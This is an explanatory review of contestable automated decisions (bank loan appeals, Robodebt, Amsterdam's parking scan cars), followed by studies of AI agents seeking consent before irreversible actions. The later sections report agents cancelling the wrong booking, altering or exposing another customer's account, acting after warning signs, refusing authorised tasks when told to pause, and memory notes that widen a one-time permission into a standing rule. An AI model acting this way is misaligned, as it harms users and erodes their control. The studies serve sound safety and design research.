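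With a group right, someone has to decide who speaks for the group, and its members may want different things. A person who has repaid a false debt wants the money back quickly, while another may prefer a long case that exposes what officials knew. The group also needs funding and evidence, as an individual does. After a ruling that averaging is unlawful, somebody still has to recalculate each person's debt. A group right is best suited to challenging a shared rule, while an individual appeal is best suited to correcting a stale record or considering a new job contract.

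### Turning reversals into corrections

An organisation can act before it faces a class action. The Ombudsman recommends that agencies report tribunal outcomes to senior executives every quarter, including how many decisions the tribunal overturned and how many cases settled or were withdrawn. Agencies would then set priorities and measurable objectives, and report progress to the head of the agency. A bank could follow a similar procedure for its internal appeals.

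It would start by recording why each reversal happened. The categories should point to what staff need to do next.

| Reason for the reversal | Example at the bank | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The file lists a repaid debt | Trace the source and check other records that came from it |
| Wrong rule or calculation | The system counts joint debts twice | Stop using the rule and recalculate every affected case |
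| Missing fact | The model has no field for a signed job contract | Add a question to the application form if this recurs |
| Different judgement | Two reviewers disagree about a borderline case | Compare how reviewers decide similar cases |
| Changed circumstances | The applicant repaid a debt after the refusal | Nothing further, since the refusal was right at the time |
| Settlement without a stated reason | The bank approves the loan before anyone reviews the file | Review the file anyway and assign a reason |

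The next step is to set a threshold for triggering an audit. When the rule itself is wrong, one case should be enough, because a rule that is unlawful for one person is probably unlawful for others. Under that threshold, Carney's decision would have triggered an audit on the day it arrived.

For the other reasons, the bank can look for unusually high numbers of reversals. Suppose wrong data normally cause four reversals a month. If reversals occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a month is about 0.8%, so ten is a sensible threshold. If each of these five reasons averaged four reversals a month, the bank could expect a false alarm about every 25 months. But these counts detect only changes. A fault present from the start is already included in the normal four, so the bank still needs to audit random samples of refusals.

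Suppose an audit finds that the credit agency recorded repayments to one creditor three months late. The bank should list every refusal from that period, say 2,000, in which a debt to that creditor appeared. It should then obtain the correct repayment dates and rerun the model. If 260 applicants exceed the cut-off, the bank should write to all of them offering to reconsider, without asking them to appeal. It should also tell the agency, whose other customers have the same wrong records. If the fault had led the bank to demand money, it should stop collecting while it checks. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia's benefits agency hold off recovery while a debt is under review or in dispute, unless the law expressly allows otherwise.

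Finally, the bank should publish how many decisions it reversed for each reason, which audits those reversals triggered, how many cases it reopened and what it changed. Publishing this exposes the bank to complaints and perhaps lawsuits, so many organisations will resist. Robodebt's history suggests that fear of publicity also keeps organisations from fixing faults they know about.

Some agencies already follow parts of this procedure. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, now analyses each incoming tribunal decision for wider implications. Comcare, which handles workers' compensation, was the only one of the four agencies that consistently tracked all the measures the Ombudsman wanted. The Ombudsman relied on documents and 14 interviews, which are good evidence of how agencies handle tribunal decisions but not of whether the agencies' own decisions have improved.

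### How to tell whether the corrections work

A fall in reversals is weak evidence that the correction worked, since people may have stopped appealing. The bank should instead check random samples of unappealed refusals from before and after the change against the creditor's records. If it finds outdated debts in 20 of 500 refusals from before the change and 2 of 500 from after it, the correction has probably worked.

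The bank can also measure what share of the people harmed got a remedy without having to ask for one. In the example above, it would count how many of the 260 applicants it reached and how many got their loans. If the bank corrects its system but reaches only 30 of them, it has done little for the people already harmed.

The bank should also record how long it takes from the first reversal that reveals a fault to the day the fault stops affecting people. For Robodebt, that took at least two years and eight months, counting from Carney's decision. The bank can test its procedure without waiting for a real fault by adding fictional reversals with a common cause to its records and seeing whether anyone orders an audit.

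## Designing a system so that its decisions can be contested

To overturn the refusal, the reviewer had to rerun the bank's model without the repaid debt. This is possible only if the bank kept the data and the version of the model used to refuse her. If the bank retrains the model every month and overwrites the old one, the new estimate may differ for reasons unrelated to her debt. *Challenging the Machine* therefore recommends that government systems be able to reproduce a challenged decision, with the same inputs still giving the same output. Engineers can build this in fairly easily from the start, but they often can't reconstruct an old version later.

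Researchers in design, law and computer science have proposed many other things a builder could provide, but they have tested very few of them on systems in use.

### From expert users to everyone affected

Hirsch and colleagues' 2017 system for evaluating psychotherapists is an early example of a system designed to be contested. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) recounts their reasoning that because models inevitably make mistakes, the people using them should be able to intervene before a prediction takes effect. Hirsch and colleagues advise builders to show how confident the system is in each output, let users correct it or add context, and record disagreements. They also recommend gathering several rounds of user feedback before launch and training users in the system's limits. At the bank, a loan officer could use low confidence figures to decide which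 files to check first.

These tools help the loan officer, but the applicant never sees them. Almada (2019) extended the idea to people outside the organisation, saying that a system should let "users and third parties" effectively seek human intervention in a decision (quoted in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*). They need enough information to make a request and somewhere to send it. Almada also warns that human intervention can be biased, so a builder should compare how well people and the system perform.

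Almada's second proposal is to let people contest a system's assumptions and design choices before it decides anything. A consumer group could then dispute whether the bank should count very old debts, or whether 0.90 is a fair cut-off. An individual appeal rarely settles such questions. But future applicants don't yet know whether the bank will refuse them, so the bank would have to recruit a representative sample or work with organisations that speak for them.

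### Five features and six practices, applied to a parking system

Alfrink's group combined proposals like these into a framework of five system features and six development practices. Amsterdam's parking cars are a good example to apply it to because they already include several of its elements.

The cars photograph number plates, and software reads them and checks a national register to see whether each driver has paid for parking or holds a permit. A driver has five minutes after the scan to pay. An inspector then checks four photos for a misread plate or an exceptional circumstance, such as unloading or waiting at a traffic light. If the inspector is unsure, a colleague goes to the street to check. If they find neither, the tax authority looks up the owner and sends a fine, which the owner can appeal online within six weeks.

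In the table, "in place" marks what Amsterdam had when the researchers described it. The rest are possible additions.

| Element | What it provides | On the parking cars |
|---|---|---|
| Feature: built-in safeguards | Limits on what the system can do alone | In place: an inspector reviews the photos before any fine. |
| Feature: interactive control | A way to correct or override an output | In place: the inspector can catch a misread plate or send someone to look. |
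| Feature: explanations | An account of what the system did and why | Partly in place: drivers can see the photos. The city could add the register entry and say why no exception applied. |
| Feature: human review on request | A person who reconsiders the decision | In place: the appeal website. |
| Feature: tools for outside scrutiny | Information about the system as a whole | Partly in place: the city has a public register of algorithms. It could add error rates and appeal results. |
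| Practice: safeguards before development | An early decision on whether to build the system and what people may contest | In place: a city commission must review new systems that process personal data. |
| Practice: agonistic development | Structured argument between developers and people who may disagree with them | Residents and delivery firms could dispute what counts as unloading. |
| Practice: quality assurance during development | Tests before launch | The city could test the software on dirty and foreign plates. |
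| Practice: quality assurance after deployment | Monitoring and correction | The city could look for streets where unusually many appeals succeed. |
| Practice: risk mitigation | Training and public information | The city could teach inspectors which plates the software often misreads. |
| Practice: third-party oversight | Scrutiny by outside bodies | In place: an ombudsman, audit offices and the courts. |

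The system does well on the features that help individual drivers. Its main weakness is probably the first review, because the inspector works for the company that runs the system for the city and usually sees only the photos. The photos may not show, for instance, that the driver was helping a disabled passenger to the door.

Outside oversight matters because individual appeals can't reach every use of a system. Alfrink's *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology* describes how Rotterdam police used scan cars during the pandemic to check whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart. In December 2022 the police received a reprimand for breaking privacy law, a problem that no appeal against a parking fine would have raised.

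### What Amsterdam's staff expected to go wrong

The researchers also wanted to know what would stop a city from building a contestable system. They made a two-minute film about an imaginary camera car that finds rubbish in the street. In the film, residents feel watched, the software mistakes someone's belongings for rubbish, and an outdated model sends collectors to the wrong places. The residents get an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and decide together what to do. The city then discards personal data before transmission, has a person check the images and updates the model regularly.

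Seven academic colleagues assessed a draft of the film. Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed the final version to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI and interviewed them about it. The researchers identified 13 obstacles in the answers, which fall under public participation, democratic control and the city's capacity.

Several interviewees said that citizens need to be confident and well informed to contest a system. Some residents wrongly believed the parking cars recorded what passers-by looked like. City staff also mistakenly described a score of 0.8 as 80% accuracy. The score measured how closely the model's outline of an object overlapped the true one.

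Interviewees also worried about "reporting inequality", in which affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish and get better service as a result. A car that scans for rubbish everywhere could correct this. But if the city adjusted the system whenever someone complained, the residents who complain most would regain their advantage. Some interviewees still thought a single complaint could justify a change that helped most people.

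On democratic control, interviewees pointed out that developers turn a council's policies into software rules, but nobody routinely updates those rules after an election. Many oversight bodies respond only to incidents. Complaint procedures still rely heavily on paper mail and can make people feel like offenders.

The city's organisation was another problem. Complaints often got lost between departments. A successful pilot could take three to five years to enter daily use, and few employees could translate legislation into technical requirements. One interviewee expected contestability to create a backlog like the one for freedom-of-information requests, where staff were two years behind.

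The researchers drew five "loops" from these interviews. Residents can contest a decision, take part in developing the system, or take part in making the policy behind it. The city also has to monitor decisions and appeals as a whole, and pass what it learns to both developers and policy-makers. If hundreds of drivers appeal because five minutes is too little time to pay, better plate recognition won't help them, and the council has to reconsider the rule. Amsterdam focused on individual appeals and participation in development.

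The study is useful mainly as a list of problems to plan for. The researchers interviewed no residents, and 10 of the 17 civil servants worked in urban innovation and research. The film also shows contestation working, so a builder can't use it to estimate how often contestation would work.

### Checking a decision against a norm

Henin and Le Métayer distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached its output, from a justification, which shows that the output is good by an outside standard. "An unpaid debt lowered your estimate to 0.86" accurately explains why the borrower was refused, but it doesn't justify the refusal, because she had repaid the debt.

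A bank could turn this distinction into a procedure with four steps:

1. Before launch, it writes down the norms that a refusal must satisfy. One might be that every debt it counts was still owed on the day of the application.
2. When the system refuses someone, it stores the evidence for each norm, such as the source and date of each debt.
3. The applicant names the norm she thinks the bank broke and sends her own evidence.
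4. A reviewer compares the two. If the bank's evidence doesn't show that the refusal met the norm, the refusal has no justification and the bank must decide again.

The norms have to come from outside the model, for example from law or lending policy. If the only norm were "refuse anyone the model scores below 0.90", a low score would always justify a refusal. Publishing the norms would also let people dispute them, although an individual reviewer might have no power to change them.

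Developers can apply the same method to a whole system by tracing a general aim through detailed requirements to the code. How much they can prove depends on the component. For the parking cars, they can check that the software waits five minutes for payment, but they can only measure how often it misreads a plate. Broad aims such as "lend responsibly" are even harder to verify because they can support either approving or refusing a loan, so the bank has to translate them into something a reviewer can check.

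Alfrink and colleagues found that Amsterdam concentrated on making explanations available and seemed less interested in, or less aware of, the need for justifications.

### Attacking a reason and recomputing the result

Computational argumentation represents a decision as a network of arguments, some of which attack others. A program applies fixed rules to decide which arguments to accept. In the simplest version, the program accepts an argument if it has no attackers or only rejected ones, and rejects an argument if any of its attackers is accepted.

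The borrower's case needs three arguments:

- A: Refuse the loan, because her estimate of 0.86 is below the cut-off.
- B: The estimate counts a debt that she had already repaid. (B attacks A.)
- C: The repayment bounced. (C attacks B.)

The network first contains only A, so the program accepts it and the bank refuses. The borrower then adds B and attaches her bank statement. Nothing attacks B, so the program accepts it and rejects A, which leaves the bank without a reason to refuse. If the company she owed reports that the payment bounced, the bank adds C. The program then accepts C, rejects B and accepts A again, and the borrower knows that she has to disprove C.

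Rejecting A doesn't get her the loan by itself, because the bank still has to rerun the model without the debt.

Evidence is often uncertain, so some versions give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. Let $b(X)$ be the initial strength of an argument $X$, and $s(X)$ its strength after the program has taken its attacker $Y$ into account. One simple rule is

$$s(X) = b(X)\,\bigl(1 - s(Y)\bigr).$$

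An argument without an attacker keeps its initial strength. Suppose A starts at 0.8, B at 0.9 and C, which is only a remark on the phone, at 0.3. B then falls to $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, and A to $0.8 \times 0.37 \approx 0.30$. If the bank refuses only when A is above 0.5, the refusal fails. If the company then sends a notice of the failed payment, raising C to 0.9, B falls to 0.09 and A recovers to about 0.73, so the refusal stands. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but whoever sets the initial strengths largely decides the case.

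### What language models add

People once had to write the arguments and rules by hand, which made the method impractical for most decisions. Language models can now draft them from ordinary documents. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes prototypes such as Argumentative LLMs and ArgRAG, in which a language model produces the arguments and a separate program calculates the result. Users can add, remove, strengthen or weaken an argument and see how the outcome changes. Another system, ArgMed-Agents, structures clinical discussions in a similar way. If a doctor adds that a patient can't safely take a drug, the program can withdraw its recommendation to prescribe it.

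These prototypes show that the approach is feasible, but they work only in constrained settings. An appeal may be harder because it has several stages. In a study covered by the review, Li and colleagues found that language models did well on individual stages of preparing an argumentative essay but worse when they had to carry out several in sequence, because early mistakes affected later stages. In an appeal, if the model misreads the date on a bank statement, the program's result will be wrong even though its calculation is correct.

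Vasileiou and colleagues add that current benchmarks mostly test isolated tasks. Researchers still need to find out whether correcting the arguments takes longer than working without the system, and whether the joint decisions contain fewer errors.

A more basic objection is that the reasons shown to the borrower may not be the ones that produced the decision. Whether they are depends on how the bank builds the system. If a credit model has already refused her and a language model then writes arguments to explain why, the network of arguments may be plausible without reflecting how the credit model decided. She could defeat every argument in it without affecting the credit model's decision.

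If the program calculates the decision from the arguments, those arguments determine the outcome. But the language model still chose which arguments to include, and perhaps how strong to make them, for reasons that stay hidden. It might give B a strength of 0.3 because the borrower writes poor English. Vasileiou and colleagues propose linking every argument to the passage it came from, which would help people notice invented evidence but not evidence the model left out. To look for hidden bias, the bank could submit the same facts in differently worded letters and compare the strengths the model assigns.

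### When several companies supply one decision

The bank may buy its credit records from an agency, its scoring model from a software company and its document reader from a third supplier. If the refusal is wrong, each can blame another. Balayn, Pi and colleagues (2024) discuss this "many hands problem" in *From Stem to Stern*, a proposal for a research workshop that reports no findings. They ask who should answer a challenge when many organisations contributed to the decision. They also ask whether contestability should cover harms earlier in the chain that a loan appeal cannot address, such as poor working conditions or the environmental effects of data centres.

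Amsterdam's experience shows that buying a system reduces control over it. The city can develop a system itself, buy a service from a company, or subsidise another organisation to carry out a policy, and it remains responsible for the policy in each case. Its contracts usually last three years, so if it decides halfway through that a supplier should disclose more, it may have to wait for the next tender. Some purchasing managers also think of their purchase as a service and forget to set conditions for the technology inside it.

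Landau and colleagues recommend that government contracts require contestability as a core feature and prevent suppliers from using trade secrets to block a challenge. A bank could do the same. The borrower should only need to complain to the bank, which would then pursue its suppliers. The bank's contracts should require the credit agency to check a disputed record by a fixed deadline, and the software company to keep old versions of the model for as long as people can appeal. A small bank may struggle to get these terms from a large supplier, and should consider that before it buys.

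### Contestation as repair

In *The Right to Contestation*, Collins, Redström and Rozendaal (2024) compare contesting a decision to repairing a machine. They draw on the Right to Repair movement, which campaigns for people to be able to fix the products they own. Farmers with John Deere tractors could replace a broken part themselves, but the tractor would not run until a certified technician approved the repair with the company's software. Some farmers used pirated software, and farm groups later brought class actions.

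A person affected by a decision can be in a similar position. The borrower knows which record is wrong and has the proof, but only the bank or the credit agency can change it. Collins and colleagues suggest borrowing the movement's tactics, including sharing knowledge and forming communities of people who know how to fix things. Builders could apply this by giving debt advisers and other independent helpers the documentation and test access they need to diagnose a faulty decision.

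The comparison has limits. A farmer owns her tractor and can repair it without affecting anyone else's, whereas the borrower doesn't own the bank's model, and changing it may alter decisions about thousands of other people. The borrower has a strong claim to correct her own record, but changes to the model need a procedure that also accounts for the other applicants.

### Scoring how contestable a system is

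A score could help a buyer compare systems. Moreira and colleagues (2025) propose a Contestability Assessment Scale that combines more than twenty criteria into one measure. But in any combined score, strong results on minor criteria can hide a fatal weakness. Suppose a bank meets 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria but gives its reviewers no authority to change a decision. It scores 95%, although no appeal can succeed. A buyer should therefore check a few essential criteria separately and reject any system that fails one.

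*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, by Hirsbrunner and colleagues, outlines a way to assess contestability without reducing it to a single score. It breaks values such as justice and accountability into criteria, the criteria into indicators, and the indicators into things an assessor can observe. For example, one indicator is whether contestation has consequences, which an assessor could check by looking for a working correction process. Hirsbrunner and colleagues admit that checklists can't guarantee contestability, but think such lists help outsiders identify flaws and discuss them with developers.

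Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, suggests that people who challenge a system that claims to make moral decisions assign numbers to express how urgent their challenges are. These numbers may help someone rank several complaints, but they can't show which of two systems is easier to contest.

### The organisation around the system

Hirsbrunner and colleagues mainly criticise design research for concentrating on individual systems and their developers. Whether people can contest a decision also depends on what an organisation does before and between projects, including how it buys technology, trains staff and treats whistleblowers. They want organisations to develop a "contestation culture", in which employees and outsiders have the skills and resources to object. They also expect some objections to come through informal routes that no designer planned.

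Hirsbrunner and colleagues' argument is conceptual and draws partly on their experience in a German project on AI for police intelligence, so it doesn't show which organisational changes work. But the Amsterdam interviews support it, because complaints got lost between departments and better software would not have prevented that. The criticism is less fair to Alfrink's framework, which includes training and outside oversight. Hirsbrunner and colleagues acknowledge this, and mainly object that the framework covers too little of how organisations govern their systems.

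They also argue that designers have little reason to consider abandoning a system, because they would see that as failure. To address this, Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies always consider not using automation, and that they plan an "off-ramp" for withdrawing a system that turns out not to be contestable enough. The team whose project would end should not be the one to decide whether to use the off-ramp.

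Little of this work has been tested in use. Alfrink's framework comes from a review of mostly theoretical papers, and his group described it in 2023 as not yet validated. In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) wrote that little of the knowledge about contestable design had been evaluated with practitioners. Hirsbrunner and colleagues likewise found few observations of how people contest systems after launch. Amsterdam does have an appeal website and photo checks, but the camera-car study didn't measure how many errors they catch.

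A builder therefore has to test the design locally. Landau and colleagues recommend having people from the communities the system will affect try to contest decisions in realistic cases before launch. Nobody in the trial should end up worse off than under the old system. The bank could take 50 past refusals it later found to be wrong and give each to a volunteer, along with the original notice and the evidence the applicant had. If only 12 of the 50 volunteers get the refusal reversed, the bank should find out where the other 38 failed and fix those steps before launch.

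## Asking for consent before an AI acts on its reading of a request

A well-designed appeal can still come too late. For example, a user might ask an assistant to cancel Sophia Silva's flight, and its search might find two bookings under that name. If the assistant cancels the wrong passenger's booking and the airline resells the seat, a reviewer can confirm the mistake but can't get the seat back. The assistant could have avoided this by asking the user, who presumably knew which passenger she meant. Asking only helps if the assistant notices what it is assuming and asks about that.

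### What the assistant adds to an instruction

To act on the request "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", an assistant has to assume that only one booking fits the name, that this user may cancel it, and that she will accept whatever refund the fare allows. People make such assumptions all the time. Zhao and colleagues start from the linguistic theory of presupposition, which holds that a listener supplies what the speaker takes for granted, "provided that nobody objects", as the philosopher David Lewis put it. For an assistant, a search result showing two bookings under that name can serve as the objection.

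Before acting, an assistant can ask the user what she means, tell her how it has interpreted her request, or ask her to approve one specific action. The examples below involve two bookings, one for Lisbon and one for Oslo.

| What the assistant puts to the user | Example | What her reply does |
|---|---|---|
| A question about meaning | "Two bookings match: Lisbon on 3 May and Oslo on 9 May. Which one should I cancel?" | Chooses between readings |
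| A statement of its reading | "I take you to mean the Lisbon booking, and I assume a voucher is fine." | Confirms or corrects the assumptions |
| A request to approve one action | "Cancel the Lisbon booking, which cost $340, for a $200 voucher? This is permanent." | Authorises that cancellation on those terms |

Clarifying what a user means is different from getting her consent to act. Suppose a user with bookings in Lisbon and Oslo asks an assistant to cancel her booking. If the assistant asks which one and she answers "Lisbon", she has settled the meaning but hasn't agreed to lose $140. If she instead approves the Lisbon cancellation, she has accepted the loss, but she may have approved the wrong cancellation if nobody told her about the Oslo booking. The assistant can cover both points by stating its reading of the request, but only if she replies, because silence may just mean that she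 hasn't seen it.

A user's consent is informed if she knows what the assistant found, what it is still unsure about, and what the action's downsides are for her. It is specific if it covers a particular action with particular details. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) say that what the assistant asks for should depend on what is missing. If the instruction lacks a required detail, the assistant should ask only for that detail. If the action would commit the user to something she hasn't approved, the assistant should state exactly what it will change and ask for approval.

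If the assistant merely can't confirm a fact, the recommended approach is to make one limited check and hand over to a person if the check fails. This spares the user questions that a search could answer. For example, an airline's system may be able to list every booking under a name, so the assistant should look there before asking the user.

### When the assistant may act

Zhao and colleagues, in their preprint of November 2026, turn these ideas into a standard. They call an action $a$ *licensed*, meaning that the assistant may take it, if every claim it relies on passes at least one of three tests. In set notation, this means

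$$\Pi(u) \subseteq E \cup R_a \cup D_a.$$

Here $u$ is the user's instruction and $\Pi(u)$ is the set of claims the action relies on, such as "one booking fits the name". Each of those claims has to belong to at least one of the three sets on the right:

- Settled ($E$): the evidence shows that the claim is true, because it holds in every situation that could have produced what the assistant has seen.
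- Resolved ($R_a$): the assistant put the claim to the user as an open question, and she then decided it in favour of the action or explicitly authorised the action as it stood.
- Disclosed ($D_a$): the assistant told the user about the claim while she could still undo the action.

The assistant has overreached if a single claim fails, however likely that claim was to be true. Human agents face a similar rule. Zhao and colleagues quote a standard restatement of American agency law, under which an agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it.

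The standard depends on how complete the list of claims is. If an assistant doesn't notice it is assuming that the user is allowed to cancel this booking, it won't check that assumption or ask about it. The preprint's experiments test only whether one record fits a description and whether a record is empty. They don't test claims about ownership or authority.

### What no assistant can do when a search hides a booking

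Some search tools return only the first match, so the assistant sees one booking whether there are one or two. If everything else it has access to is also the same in both cases, it will act without asking first just as often when there are two bookings as when there is one, because it chooses each step from what it has seen so far.

The general result allows for small differences. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the probabilities that the assistant acts before its first question when one booking exists and when two do. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the probability distributions of everything it reads up to that point. Then

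$$|\alpha_1 - \alpha_2| \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_2),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_1$ and $P_2$ give to any set of possible transcripts. If that distance is 0.05 and the assistant cancels in 96% of cases with one booking, it will cancel in at least 91% of cases with two.

An assistant needs new information from the tool or the user, not just better instructions, to tell apart two situations that look identical to it. If a warning in its prompt lowers cancellations from 96% to 30% when one booking exists, it also lowers them to 30% when two exist. The assistant makes fewer mistakes, but only by questioning most of the users whose requests were clear.

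### Tests with one booking and with two

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 tasks like the flight cancellation. Each agent could search, open a record and take one irreversible action. They tested 36 earlier agents and, separately, three of the newest models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The table shows how often the agents acted without asking, with the flight cancellation as the example.

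| What the search showed | Earlier agents, on average | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only booking that exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
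| Both bookings | 20% | 0% |

Most earlier agents correctly reported how many bookings matched when asked separately, and most of those still acted in at least a quarter of their runs, so not knowing the count doesn't explain the 54%. The agents rarely acted after opening the second booking, but acted in about three quarters of the runs in which they hadn't opened it. Because they chose whether to open it, this comparison can't prove that opening it stopped them. The drop from 54% to 20% is stronger evidence because the researchers decided which search each agent got.

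The newest models opened the second booking every time they saw a count of two, and never cancelled. In one run, Opus 5.5 gave the route, date and fare of both bookings and asked which one to cancel. But when the search gave no sign of a second booking, all three models nearly always cancelled the one they saw. The fault lay in the tool, because its description gave them no reason to doubt that the list was complete.

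By stating an assumption, the user can also give an agent something to check, or mislead it. In another 16 tasks, she asks for something like deleting a folder and adds that it is empty, although its record shows one item. Among 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when such a claim was true, the false claim led to action in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when she said nothing about the contents. But when the flight request ended with "There is only one", 18 earlier agents acted more often despite the count of two, in 78% of runs instead of 65%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check claims about the record they are about to change and trust the user about any other record they can't see.

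### Two customers with the same name

An AI shop assistant faces the same problem when two customers share a name. Zhao and colleagues studied this with the retail part of tau-bench, a standard test in which an AI agent handles a simulated customer's orders. The agent's lookup tool takes a name and postcode and returns the first account that matches. No two customers in the released tasks share both, so the original test could not show what happens when they do. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 tasks and ran 13 earlier agents on them.

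When the tool returned the other customer's account first, the agents changed that account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed its data in over 90%. Two of the newest models, which ran 40 of the tasks, changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations.

The researchers then tried three replacement tools. The table averages over both orders in which the two accounts could appear, so the original tool's error rate is about half the figure above. The simulated customer knew her street in all these conversations.

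| What the lookup tool returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first match (original tool) | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with house numbers partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| No account until the customer's street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Listing every match reduced wrong changes, but the agents read both customers' profiles to tell them apart and then repeated details from the wrong profile. Hiding part of the address led the agents to ask the customer to choose between two streets. In nearly two thirds of the relevant conversations, this question revealed the name of the other customer's street. The table's third column doesn't include these disclosures.

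The street check avoids this by asking for a detail instead of offering a choice. The software compares the customer's answer with the accounts and shows the agent nothing until one matches. The two zeros follow from this design when the customer is truthful and knows her street. The useful finding is that the check barely reduced task completion, which was 66.0% when no second customer existed. The researchers didn't test customers who lie about their street or don't know it. Anyone who knows a customer's street could pass the check, so a real shop would still need to verify identity.

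It is less clear how often this happens outside the experiment. In a survey of 418 lookup tools, about two in five of the general-purpose tools that cap their results gave no sign that more existed. But nearly all of those return at least ten records, so if two people shared a name, they would show both. Builders should worry most about tools that return a single record, and should make those tools report when other records match.

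### Approval for one unchanged action

The terms of an action may change after the user approves it but before the assistant carries it out. If a user agrees to cancel her Lisbon flight for a $200 voucher and the airline then cuts the voucher to $50, her approval no longer covers the cancellation.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that stores what the user has authorised, the facts it has from trusted sources such as the airline, and the values it calculates from them. The software gives each entry a version number and records which entries depend on which. When something changes, it invalidates only the entries that depend on it. For example, if a user booking for two passengers changes the second one's travel date, the software invalidates the flight chosen for that passenger but keeps the first passenger's arrangements.

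When the assistant proposes an action, the software authorises it, blocks it because it breaks a rule the user can't waive, or works out the smallest set of facts and approvals still missing. For example, if a user has capped a fare at $100 and the quote rises from $80 to $120, the software has to tell her the fare is $20 over her limit and get her approval to raise it for that booking.

Some consequences need separate approval. For example, a user who approves paying a $348 fare with a $500 non-refundable certificate may not realise that this forfeits the remaining $152. Just before the assistant acts, the software rechecks that every fact and permission behind the action is still current. If the assistant has changed any detail, the software treats it as a new action.

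The researchers tested this with three models on 164 airline and retail tasks, for 492 runs in all. Runs with an unauthorised or otherwise unsafe change fell from 75 to 8. In five of the six combinations of model and task type, the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. The researchers also built cases in which permissions or facts changed after approval. The full method allowed no unsafe actions in these cases. Software that reused old approvals allowed them in 702 cases, and software that skipped the separate approval of consequences allowed them in 351.

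Developers have to write the rules for which facts and consequences matter for each action, and mistakes in those rules can make the method fail. For example, if no rule requires a check for people with the same name, the software could enforce the user's approval exactly and still let the assistant cancel the wrong Sophia Silva's flight. The tests also used simulated users, who may read a request for approval more carefully than real people do.

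### Whether assistants stop when they should

An agent that refused every request would never take a wrong action, so a fair test has to include requests it should carry out. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent has everything it needs. The other version has one change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, contradictory records, or a broken tool, and the agent has to refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero, and one that chooses at random gets 25% at most.

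The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. They were no more careful when a mistake would change something than when the task only asked for a report.

Seven models stopped too late, pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other only after cancelling a flight. Among the tasks where the problem appeared partway through, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool's output. The agents described earlier similarly saw a count of two and cancelled anyway.

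The best current assistants would probably do better than these figures suggest, because the 17 models are older than the three that Zhao and colleagues found never acted on a counted second match. But *AGENTABSTAIN* covers many more kinds of problem, including contradictory evidence, on which the average score was only 28%. A model that has learned to open a second booking may still fail to notice that two documents disagree.

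### Telling the assistant to ask

Adding a line to the assistant's instructions telling it to ask first worked poorly in *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), a test of 17 open-weight models that make bookings for a simulated user. One of the user's standing rules is to ask before sharing either of two named personal details. In ordinary bookings, agents sent such a detail without asking in 22% of runs, nearly always because the service needed it. When the user's stored preferences recorded that she was undecided about a requirement and wanted the agent to ask before booking, agents asked in only 46% of runs.

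On two of the models, the researcher added an instruction to ask when unsure. The share of bookings that met all the user's requirements, including her consent rules, rose by 3 points on one model and 4 on the other, but neither rise was statistically significant. Spelling out the six things the agent should check raised the share more, by 9 and 5 points. The instruction to ask when unsure may have done so little because an agent that skips a question it was already told to ask probably isn't unsure.

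Stronger wording can greatly reduce how often agents choose for the user, but it often makes them too cautious. Zhao and colleagues told agents not to choose if more than one record fitted or a record contradicted the user. With a count of two, this instruction cut the share of runs in which agents acted from 54% to 9%. But 16 of the 36 earlier agents also mostly stopped acting when a single record matched, and only 7 learned to tell the cases apart.

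Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found a similar overreaction in a small trial with human-resources and server-management tasks. GPT-4o carried out 19 of 24 fully authorised tasks without special instructions, but only 1 when its prompt told it when to pause. They then moved the rule from the prompt into software that intercepts each action. The software checks for required details, confirms the current state, and has a separate model judge whether the user has authorised the action. With this software, GPT-4o carried out 22 of the authorised tasks and stopped at 90% of the 120 risky ones.

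The sample of 24 tasks is small, but the result fits with Wang and colleagues' larger test, which also enforced consent outside the model. Builders should put the consent rule in the software that carries out the action and treat the prompt as an extra safeguard.

### Permission for one chore that becomes a rule

Assistants increasingly keep notes about their users between sessions, and a note can extend a permission far beyond what the user gave. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later.

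Across five models, 69% to 94% of the notes turned the remark into a standing rule. One note reads that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". An AI model compared 599 notes with the user's words and rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said.

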